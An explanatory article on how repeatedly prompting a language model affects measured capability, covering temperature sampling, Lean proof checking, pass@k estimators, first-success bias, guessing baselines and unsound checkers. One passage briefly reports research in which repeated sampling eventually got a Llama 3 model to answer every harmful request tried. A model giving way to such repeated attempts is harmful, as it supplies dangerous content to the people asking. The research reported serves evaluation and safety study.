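# Does prompting a language model until it solves a problem measure its capability?

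## What happens when a model is asked the same problem again

Repeated prompting means giving a language model the same problem many times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A language model is a program that generates text, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. An attempt runs from the prompt to a submitted answer or proof. Researchers use repeated prompting in tests of programming and mathematics, and most of all in theorem proving, where a computer can check each proof so nobody has to read the failures. A model may fail several hundred times and succeed once, and it is not obvious what to conclude about the model from that result.

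### Why the answers differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model computes new scores from the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

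The formula has one adjustable number in it, the temperature T. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the favourite has a probability of about 64% and the outsider about 2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the favourite to 87% and cuts the outsider to roughly 0.1%. Raising it to 2 brings the favourite down to 45% and lifts the outsider to 8%.

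Suppose the model can reach a proof only by choosing that unlikely token. At a temperature of 1, it does so about once in 50 tries, at 2 about once in 13, and at 0.5 about once in a thousand. But a high temperature also makes a mistake more likely at every other point in the proof.

One different token also changes everything after it, because the model computes each later score from the text so far. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of only 20 tokens. Many current models also write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, which gives two attempts even more room to diverge. They may share a first line and end up with quite different strategies.

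*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains in a footnote that at a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Asking again should then return the same text, but in practice it sometimes does not. Commercial services process many users' requests together in batches, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that the make-up of a batch, or a small numerical difference in the hardware, can slightly shift the probabilities even when the prompt is identical.

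The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that one fresh attempt at a given problem succeeds under fixed conditions. At a temperature of zero, with everything else held fixed, p is either 0 or 1, so a second attempt gives the same result as the first. At a temperature of 1, the same model may have a p of 0.3 or 0.002 on the same problem. So p depends on the problem, the model, its settings and the prompt.

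### What Lean does

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user writes a theorem as a formal statement, followed by its proof. Compiling the file checks the proof, and Lean returns an error message if something is wrong. In a theorem-proving test, the model receives the formal statement and has to write the proof, usually with access to Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean.

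A simple example is the theorem that adding any natural number m to zero gives m. Here is a first attempt at proving it.

```
theorem zero_plus (m : Nat) : 0 + m = m := rfl
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement, and `rfl`, short for reflexivity, is the whole proof. Lean checks it by unfolding the definitions on both sides and seeing whether the results match. This works for 2000 + 2000 = 4000. It also works for m + 0 = m, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, starting with the case where that number is zero. It fails for 0 + m = m because the second number is an unspecified m, so Lean cannot unfold the sum far enough. Rothgang (2024), in *Why is `2+2=4 := rfl`?*, noted this contrast on the Lean community's chat forum after participants at a workshop in Berlin had puzzled over what `rfl` can prove.

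When `rfl` fails, the error message is that the left-hand side "is not definitionally equal to the right-hand side". The online tutorial *Proofs* shows this message for the false statement 1 + 1 = 3, but `rfl` also fails on 0 + m = m, which is true. A rejection therefore means that this proof does not work, but another proof might.

Another one does. Lean's own manual, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, notes that this fact needs a proof by induction, in which one proves the statement for zero and then shows that if it holds for some number it also holds for the next. A second attempt might read:

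```
theorem zero_plus (m : Nat) : 0 + m = m := by
  induction m with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ d ih => omega
```

The `zero` line covers 0 + 0 = 0, where `rfl` is enough. The `succ` line covers the step from d to d + 1. It uses `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, together with `ih`, the assumption that 0 + d = d. Lean accepts the file.

A proof checker's acceptance is a fairly strong but narrow guarantee. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), it establishes that the exact formal statement follows from the stated logic, axioms and libraries. It does not establish that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Testers also have to screen out proofs that contain `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

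### The loop and its three forms

A program can give a model the same problem repeatedly in a simple loop. It sends the model a prompt containing the problem statement, and the model returns an attempt. A checker then accepts or rejects the attempt. In theorem proving the checker is Lean; elsewhere it may be an answer key, another model or a person. If the checker accepts the attempt, the loop stops. Otherwise, the program prompts the model again, until it has used up the budget, which is the limit on attempts, tokens, money or time for one problem. The information the program gives the model on later attempts varies a good deal between loops.

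In a fresh retry, the model sees only the original prompt, so attempts differ only because of sampling. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran loops of this kind on hard problems from miniF2F, a collection of competition and course problems. Their prompt held little more than the theorem and a one-line instruction to produce a correct and complete proof. Because no attempt depends on an earlier one, fresh retries have no inherent order. A laboratory can run 400 of them at the same time on 400 machines, and the number assigned to the successful attempt is arbitrary.

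In repair, the model sees its failed attempt, the error message, or both. Li and Li use all three variants, and each prompt begins with a notice that an earlier proof did not verify in Lean. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) uses a more demanding prompt that gives the number of the failed round, marks where the error occurred, and asks for a detailed analysis of the error message before any new proof.

Such messages can hold useful information. In *Functional Programming in Lean*, an introduction from Lean's official site, a proof of a theorem much like the one above substitutes one side of an equation for the other in the wrong direction. Lean's message shows what is left to prove, which has become longer instead of shorter, and adding one arrow fixes the mistake. Lean users routinely work this way. The Lean community's *The Natural Numbers and Induction in Lean* recommends writing certain proofs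 one step at a time and checking the errors to see how far Lean got.

In repair, each attempt depends on the earlier ones. A bad idea in attempt 3 is still in the prompt for attempt 4, and by attempt 60 the history may be too long to fit. Li and Li dropped the oldest attempts once the history passed about 24,500 characters, so the prompt for one of their two models held only about its last seven failures.

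*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer runs of repair. Its program, built at Meta, lets the model edit a Lean file and compiles every edit, so the model sees errors immediately. When the model submits the file, a separate validator checks it against the original statement. If the validator rejects it, a model summarizes what the work so far has established and what has failed, and the run continues from that summary until a proof passes or the money runs out. Among the runs that ended in an accepted proof, the highest number of rounds of this reflection was 1,123, and the longest active working time was 95 hours. Moalla and colleagues count each run as a single attempt. Under the plainer definition, in which an attempt ends when the model submits something, such a run is a long chain of repairs. A success on the "first attempt" in one paper can therefore involve far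 more work than a success on the 400th in another.

In the third form, a person helps while the model works. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on an open problem about a network of m³ points with three arrows leaving each point. The task was to find a rule, for every m above 2, that divides the arrows into three closed tours, each visiting every point exactly once. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how his friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, using Knuth's exact wording and adding instructions to keep a written record of progress. Stappers restarted the session when random errors stopped it, losing some results, and had to remind the model to keep the record after every two or three test programs. About an hour in, on what the model labelled its 31st exploration, it produced a construction that worked for m = 3, 5,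 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested it on every odd m up to 101. Knuth then proved that it works for all odd m, and Kim Morrison, of the Lean community, formalized the proof in Lean.

Even values of m went less well. Stappers asked the model to continue, but after a while it could no longer write and run its own test programs properly, and he stopped. He later gave it about four more hours. Progress improved once he suggested a particular piece of solving software, though a full solution did not come out of that session either. (Other people, using other models, soon found one.)

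It is hard to say how many attempts the odd case took, because one could count the whole session as one attempt, or count each of the 31 explorations, or count each restart. Stappers also did several jobs that a program does in the other two forms, such as deciding when to continue and when to give up, and at least one that a simple program cannot do, which was to suggest a better tool. Some of the credit for the results of those sessions is his, and counting attempts would not measure how much.

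### A theorem proved on attempt 400

Now take an invented case, simpler than any of these. A researcher writes a theorem in Lean and sets a program to ask one model for a proof, with the same prompt each time, a temperature of 1 and no memory of earlier attempts. Lean rejects the first 399 proofs. It accepts the 400th, the program stops, and the researcher announces that the model has proved the theorem. Somebody who reads the announcement might take it to support any of four claims:

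1. A proof of this theorem exists.
2. This system, meaning the model, the prompt, Lean and a budget of at least 400 attempts, can find a proof of it.
3. This model can prove theorems like this one.
4. This model proves such theorems reliably.

The first claim is about mathematics and rests on the proof that Lean accepted. The number of attempts it took to find the proof doesn't affect whether it is valid. The claim could be wrong only if Lean's checker has a fault or the formal statement doesn't match the original problem.

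The second claim is about a whole system, of which the model is one part. Jiang and colleagues argue that AI work on research-level mathematics should be assessed this way, by evaluating the entire workflow, including the tools, the resources used and any human help. Whether the system would solve the problem again is a separate question, since another run of the same program might need 100 attempts, or 1,000.

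People are likely to disagree most over the third claim. In its favour, the model wrote every line of the proof, and Lean only rejected 399 attempts and accepted one. Blind luck is also not a serious explanation, because a program that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof even 20 tokens long in 400 billion tries. On the other side, the model didn't indicate which of its 400 attempts was valid, so without Lean the researcher would have 400 candidate proofs, nearly all of them wrong. The claim is also about "theorems like this one", but the evidence covers only one theorem. How much each point matters depends partly on the meaning of "can", which people use both for what someone does on demand and for what someone has managed once.

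The fourth claim requires a high p. One success in 400 attempts suggests a p of around 0.25%, though a single run that stopped at its first success is a poor basis for an estimate. Researchers usually report test results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a test. A model can have a high pass@400 even if its p is low on many of those problems.

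The announcement also omits facts relevant to more than one of the claims: whether the training data included a proof of the theorem, whether anyone reworded the prompt between attempts, and how many other theorems the researcher tried. If the program ran on 200 theorems with a limit of 400 attempts each, and the model proved only this one, it would still be true that the model proved it on attempt 400, but there would also be 79,600 failed attempts on the other 199.

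## How the solve rate grows with the number of attempts

A small chance of success becomes a large one quickly when a program can keep trying. If a fresh attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Fresh retries do not influence one another, so the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

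For a single problem, this is pass@k. The table gives its value for five success rates.

| p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 32 | k = 100 | k = 400 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 33% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 27.5% | 63% | 98% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 97% | 99.997% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |

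A model that fails 99 times in 100 has a better than one in four chance of solving the problem within 32 attempts, and a 63% chance within 100. In general, when the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3/p attempts give about 95%. If p is 0.25% for the invented theorem from the previous section, 400 attempts would produce at least one success roughly two times in three.

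A large k also hides differences in p. A p of 50% is five times as high as a p of 10%, but after 100 attempts the two solve rates differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The formula assumes that p stays the same across attempts, so it suits fresh retries but not repair or runs where someone rewords the question partway through.

### Estimating pass@k from a sample

Nobody knows p in advance, so testers estimate pass@k from the attempts they have run. Kulal and colleagues used the most direct method in their 2019 work on turning pseudocode into programs. They generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. This estimate is right on average but noisy. When p is 1%, for example, the true pass@100 is 63%, but a problem's score after 100 attempts is either 0% or 100%.

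Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, replaced this with the method that most researchers now use. Their paper introduced Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with tests that run the model's code. They generated more attempts than they needed: n per problem, where n is at least k. They counted the c attempts that passed and then asked how often a random selection of k attempts from the n would contain no success. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimate is

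1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose a model writes ten proofs of a theorem, Lean accepts two, and a tester wants to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five proofs from ten. In 56 of them, all five come from the eight failures. The chance of drawing five failures is 56/252, or 22%, so the estimate is 78%.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. Any five of the ten proofs are independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)⁵. Averaging over all 252 groups of five doesn't change the expected value, and it reduces the noise by using every proof.

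Putting the observed success rate of 2/10 into the original formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Chen and colleagues showed that this method underestimates the solve rate on average, and that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. The failure probability follows a curve as p changes, so underestimating p raises it by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

The number of attempts to run beyond k depends on the compute budget. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts for k up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst-case error and recommends running two to four times k attempts.

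The formula also requires n to count complete attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes coding-agent evaluations that instead set n to the number of tests run on one submission and c to the number it passed. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed the task, yet with k = 5 the formula gives it 97.6%. A program that passes two of five tests gets 100%. Most of the paper's evidence comes from simulated agents, so it is unclear how many published scores contain this mistake.

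### What the average over problems hides

Because pass@k is an average over problems, very different models can have the same score. Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while model B has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, A scores 50% and B scores 1%. More attempts don't raise A's score, but B reaches 50% at 69 attempts and solves practically every problem at 1,000.

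A is the better model for someone who needs one answer and cannot check it, while B is better for someone who has a reliable checker and can easily run many attempts. Neither pass@1 nor pass@1,000 alone is enough to describe a model's performance. For example, a model with a p of 50% on every problem has the same pass@1 as A but would solve 99.9% of the problems within ten attempts.

Real models usually have a wide spread of success rates. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems on which Codex had a p of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred attempts would almost certainly solve the first two, but would solve the third only about 39% of the time. Over the whole test, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. If p had been 28.8% on every problem, ten attempts would have been enough for about 97%. (The two scores may also reflect different settings. For a smaller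 version of the model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, since variety matters more when only one attempt has to succeed.)

The same reasoning applies to a much smaller test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of the OpenAI model GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems. Staff at Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, first gave the model the problems through its web app and graded the answers by hand. They then ran it again on their usual scaffold, the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two, so it solved four in both runs and four in only one.

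If p had been 12.5% on every problem, two runs would have solved about 11 problems between them, probably with none or one in common. If every p had been either 0 or 1, both runs would have solved the same six. The actual result is closer to the second case. The model could solve a few problems fairly dependably, solved a few others sometimes, and probably had little chance on many. Epoch reports the combined score as a pass@2 of 17%. This use of the term is slightly loose because the two attempts used different tools, so some of the difference between the runs may be due to the tools rather than chance.

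Researchers have also looked for models whose ranking reverses as k grows, as it does for A and B. The best-known claim of such a reversal is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model produces answers, a checker scores them, and the training makes successful answers more likely. In 2025, Yue and colleagues published plots in which trained models had higher solve rates than the models they started from at k = 1, but lower ones by k = 256. These plots have contributed to a debate about whether the training adds any new ability.

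Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, examined whether such crossings are more than noise. Estimates at neighboring values of k, such as 50 and 51, come from the same attempts, so a whole stretch of the curve can shift up or down by chance. Yang compared each pair of models problem by problem and accepted a crossing only if the trained model was reliably ahead at some small k and reliably behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine publicly available trained models, including four from the original plots, with ordinary limits on answer length. One narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for multiple tests.

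Whether a crossing appeared depended heavily on the limit on answer length. With one model, DeepScaleR, and the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an unreliable one at 16,000 and a reliable one at 32,000. The untrained model tends to write longer answers, so the 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of its attempts but only 12% of the trained model's. Attempts cut off before reaching an answer count as wrong.

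Some reversals persisted. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, training raised the solve rates of two 1.5-billion-parameter models by 8 and 11 percentage points at k = 1 but lowered them by about 2 points at k = 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss. Yang traced the losses to 2–3% of the problems, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Before training, the smaller model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the trained models solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none.

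Most published crossings of solve-rate curves would need far more data to confirm. Yang calculates that extra attempts are more useful on new problems than on the same ones. In one comparison, a test with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts at each would detect a real loss 88% of the time, while a test with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts at each, the same total number of attempts, would detect it 49% of the time.

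### Curves up to 10,000 attempts

The largest public record of repeated attempts is in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave several models up to 10,000 fresh attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. The paper measured coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. The models are old and weak by current standards, but this makes the effect of repeated attempts easier to see.

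Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. An even smaller model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition math problems graded only on the final answer. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks models to fix reported bugs in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%.

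Brown and colleagues also tested models on 130 problems written in Lean. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 attempted each proof 10,000 times, with a limit of 200 tokens per attempt. Both scored higher than OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt per problem.

Several attempts with a weaker model may cost less than one attempt with a stronger model and solve more problems. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts with a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11 in total, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

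All eight Pythia models failed to solve any of the competitive programming problems, even after 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts put p below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but don't prove that p is zero.

Most of the curves had a similar shape. Brown and colleagues found that the formula exp(akᵇ) described coverage fairly well, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted separately for each model and test. The fit was worst on the Lean problems. When coverage is already high, the formula implies that the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of k, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten always cuts that share by the same factor, whether from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

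This is odd, because the failure probability on any single problem, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls much faster than that. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) investigates the difference. It first checks data on 128 MATH problems, where the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, and only the average across problems fell more slowly.

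If a test's problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that a problem remains unsolved after k independent attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). This is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is a problem's success rate. On average, 1% of the problems remain unsolved after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. For a single problem with a success rate of 1%, the same increase in attempts cuts the chance of failure much more sharply, from 37% to 0.004%.

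The average falls slowly because the easy problems are solved early. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a success rate p below roughly 1/k, so the curve depends on how many problems have success rates that low. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero, for some positive b, then the negative logarithm of pass@k shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ once k is large. Under mild conditions the reverse is also true, so a power law in the average implies that the density has this form near zero.

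They also found an exception that fits the theory. In separate experiments, researchers had repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests. One version of Llama 3 answered every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of near-impossible requests, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

A smooth upward curve therefore mostly reflects the mix of problems. The model does not improve between attempts, and the curve can't be used to predict whether it will eventually prove a particular theorem after 1,000 failed attempts.

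It is also risky to extend such a curve past the data. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem determine pass@k only for k up to n, however many problems the test contains. They construct two sets of success rates that produce identical results at 64 attempts per problem. With more attempts, the failure rate continues to fall as a power law in one set but eventually falls exponentially in the other.

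They then applied the idea to Brown and colleagues' published data, in which a version of Llama 3 left 3.1% of the MATH problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts. From only 16 attempts per problem, even on an unlimited number of similar problems, one could have concluded only that this figure lay between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to between 3.1% and 3.2%. More problems do make a comparison more precise, as Yang says, but only more attempts per problem can extend it to a larger k. Narrower forecasts from fewer attempts require an assumption about how many very hard problems there are.

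### Stopping at the first success

All of these methods assume that the tester decides in advance how many attempts to run, but the program in the invented case stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof.

With no limit on the budget, such a program will eventually succeed whenever p is above zero, because (1 − p)ᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows. p is very often above zero because the sampling formula gives every token some probability, so any proof that fits within the length limit has some chance of appearing, unless the software has been set to exclude unlikely tokens. Brown and colleagues likewise note that any model that gives every token some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Even picking tokens at random would eventually succeed. Success alone is therefore almost no evidence about the model, and the useful evidence is K, the number of the attempt that succeeded.

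The natural estimate of p is 1/K, which gave the 0.25% for the invented theorem. On average, this estimate is too high. Its expected value is

−p ln(p) / (1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a p of 1% that comes to 4.65%, nearly five times the true rate. Lucky runs cause most of the error. One run in 100 succeeds on its first attempt and produces an estimate of 100%, which alone adds a full percentage point to the average. A typical run is less misleading. Half of all runs finish within 69 attempts, and a success on attempt 69 gives an estimate of 1.4%.

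A single run also leaves a wide range of possible values for p. If the first success comes on attempt 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13% to 17.6%. At the lowest value, a success by attempt 20 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at the highest, a wait of at least 20 attempts would be equally rare. If the first success comes on attempt 400, the interval runs from 0.006% to 0.92%. In both cases the highest value is about 140 times the lowest. A longer wait lowers the whole range but doesn't make it relatively narrower, because there is still only one success.

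Researchers can estimate p better by keeping the program running after it succeeds. Ten successes in a planned 4,000 attempts would also suggest a p of 0.25%, but with a range of about 0.12% to 0.46%. Even waiting for a second success helps, because if it comes on attempt N, 1/(N − 1) is an unbiased, though still rough, estimate of p. Researchers who only want the proof have no reason to run these extra attempts, so the published attempt count is often the only evidence available.

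Runs that never succeed also help estimate p. After 400 failures in a row, p is probably below 0.75%. Reporting only the successful runs would make the estimates even worse.

Stopping early does much less harm in a benchmark with many problems and a fixed limit on attempts. The share of problems solved within the first k attempts is an unbiased estimate of pass@k, for any k up to the limit. Kulal and colleagues used this method, which is noisy but avoids further attempts at problems the model has already solved. A tester cannot put the stopped runs into Chen and colleagues' formula, which requires the number of attempts, n, to be fixed beforehand. With one success in K attempts, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1/K, and the bias returns. Singh and Singh point out more generally that attempt counts that depend on the results need a different statistical model.

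### Estimating p instead

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that models should be ranked by their average p, with a margin of error, instead of by pass@k, because pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few attempts.

Their method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so after c successes in N attempts at a problem, the estimate of p is (c + 1)/(N + 2). Two successes in ten attempts give 25% instead of 20%, and no successes in ten give about 8% instead of zero. The method then averages these estimates over the test and calculates how uncertain the average is. If the uncertainty ranges of two models overlap, the tester should not declare a winner.

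Hariri and colleagues used four mathematics contests to measure how many attempts it takes for a ranking of models to settle. Each model made 80 attempts at every problem, and the ranking from all 80 served as the reference. The researchers then resampled the attempts many times and recorded when the ranking matched the reference and stayed there. In a comparison of 11 models, their method needed an average of 44 attempts per problem on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49. On AIME 2025, 80 attempts were often too few for any method's ranking to settle.

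Ranking models with similar success rates takes even more attempts. In a simulation with 30 questions, Hariri and colleagues compared two invented models whose true average success rates were 60.8% and 62.1%. The method ranked them correctly 84% of the time after 80 attempts per question, and 95% of the time after about 200.

The comparison with pass@k is less decisive than the paper's title implies. Hariri and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior, their method always ranks models the same way as average accuracy, which is pass@1. The reference ranking is also based on average accuracy, so the contest results mainly show that pass@1 predicts a pass@1 ranking better than pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8 does. Some of the disagreement between the pass@k rankings and the reference ranking may be real, because models can change places as k grows. Noise also contributes, since every method in the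 simulation eventually reached the same ranking, but pass@k did so more slowly.

Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its variance, so testers must estimate its uncertainty by resampling. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) has since derived the estimator's exact distribution and variance for a given success rate. The advice to report a margin of error is sound, but it applies equally to pass@k.

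An even prior is also a poor choice for hard theorems because it assumes that half of all problems have a p above 50%. If a model first proves a theorem on attempt 400, the even prior gives an estimate of 2/402, or 0.5%, which is twice 1/K, and 1/K already tends to be too high. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues instead derive a prior from the results on all the problems in a test. This prior can include a group of problems with a p of practically zero. They use it to estimate pass@k from fewer attempts, so pass@k can still be used with a Bayesian approach.

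Average p is the better measure for someone who will ask a question once and rely on the answer, and it takes fewer attempts to estimate well. But a laboratory that plans to run 1,000 attempts on each theorem and keep any proof that Lean accepts needs to know pass@1,000. If it chose by average p, it would pick model A, which can never prove half of the theorems, over model B, which would prove nearly all of them.

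## What the checker contributes and how it fails

A laboratory that runs 1,000 attempts on each theorem benefits from a high pass@1,000 only because Lean identifies the attempt that worked. Without a checker, the laboratory can lose much of that benefit.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalyses Brown and colleagues' data on 128 MATH problems. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave at least one right answer to 98% of them. But when a system had to submit a single answer and chose the most common one, it was right only about 43% of the time.

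### What a sound checker changes

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong attempt. With a sound checker, a proof accepted on attempt 8,000 is as valid as one accepted on the first. Lean can also check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, whereas an answer key exists only if somebody has already solved the problem.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, gave their largest model up to 8,192 attempts at each of 244 miniF2F problems. It proved 61.9% with one attempt and 88.9% with 8,192. If the checking was sound, the proofs that account for the extra 27 percentage points are as valid as the rest.

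A checker can also reject correct attempts, but this matters less when the program can make many attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that the program can keep generating attempts until the checker accepts a correct one. This isn't possible with only one attempt. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, discarding every fix that a model-based checker flagged as doubtful cut the success rate of single attempts from 32.5% to 25.1%.

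### How much selection can add

Selecting from k attempts can multiply the chance of success by at most k, because the chance that at least one attempt succeeds cannot exceed k × p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Picking one of k attempts supplies at most log₂(k) bits of information. That is 13 bits, or 13 yes-or-no answers, for 8,192 attempts, and about 8.6 bits for the 400 attempts in the invented case.

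Selecting one of 8,192 attempts supplies at most 13 bits of information, which is too little to specify a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 (15.6 bits). Specifying a particular 20-token proof takes about 312 bits. A program that picks tokens at random has only about one chance in 10⁹⁰ of writing that proof within 8,192 attempts. For a model to have an even chance, each attempt must have about a one in 12,000 chance of succeeding, which means the model supplies roughly 299 of the 312 bits.

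This calculation exaggerates the model's share somewhat, because most theorems have many valid proofs and Lean's built-in procedures complete some of the steps. Floris van Doorn joked in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, that some earlier models had basically learned to give two useful arguments to `nlinarith`, a procedure for proving inequalities. Even so, Lean's verdicts alone cannot turn random text into proofs. This limit applies only to fresh retries, since an error message or a human hint can add more information.

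### Answers short enough to guess

Selection can contribute more when a test checks only a final answer. Answers in the AIME contest are integers from 0 to 999, so specifying one takes only about 10 bits, and selection from 1,000 attempts could supply all of them. A program that guesses uniformly among these integers has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. If it never repeats a guess, it is certain to be right once.

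Guessing is easier still when some answers are more common than others. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested this on the same 128 MATH problems by trying the most frequent answers from the MATH training set, in order, on every problem. With 1,000 guesses per problem, this method solved 73% of the problems without using the questions.

All eight Pythia models did worse than the list. Even with 10,000 attempts, Pythia-160M reached only 57%, less than the list reached with 1,000 guesses. The comparison slightly favours the list, because it never repeats an answer and the models often do. But the comparison still removes most of the reason to think these models had a hidden ability to solve the problems.

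Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B, the largest of the eight, reached the correct answer. Nine had faulty reasoning. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model derived 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to be the right number of miles. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to simpler school problems by a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

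The stronger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, solved 97% of the MATH problems when given 1,000 attempts at each. Ten attempts by the model plus 990 guesses from the list solved 91%. This broadly fits the view Yona and colleagues suggest, that a model either knows the answer or can do little better than an informed guess. However, the six-point difference represents about eight problems on which hundreds of extra attempts by the model did help. On 128 factual questions about people, places and other entities, guessing from a list eventually beat the models, partly because some types of question had few possible answers.

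A test with short answers therefore needs a guessing baseline at the same k. Yona and colleagues divide a model's gain over this baseline by the share of problems the baseline leaves unsolved. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct at k = 1,000, the gain is 24 of a possible 27 points, or 89%. The Pythia models score below the baseline, so their figure is negative.

### How false acceptances accumulate

An unsound checker creates a different problem, because each additional attempt also gives it another chance to accept a wrong answer. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being correct and accepted and a 2% chance of being wrong and accepted, and the program stops at the first acceptance.

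| Attempts allowed | Accepts something | Accepts a correct attempt | Accepts a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 31.7% | 63.5% |
| 1,000 | ~100% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Two thirds of first acceptances are wrong at any k. A tester who trusted this checker would report a solve rate of 95% after 100 attempts, when the true figure is 32%. Iyengar gives the general formula. If a is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that the checker accepts it at all, the chance of ending with a correct attempt is

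(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ).

As k grows, this approaches a/s and never passes it.

Over a whole test, the share of acceptances that are wrong usually rises with k. Suppose a model has a p of 50% on half the problems and 0% on the rest, where the checker accepts 1% of its wrong attempts. About 2% of acceptances are wrong with one attempt per problem, and 39% are wrong with 100. The share rises because the model solves the easy problems early, after which any new acceptances are the checker's mistakes.

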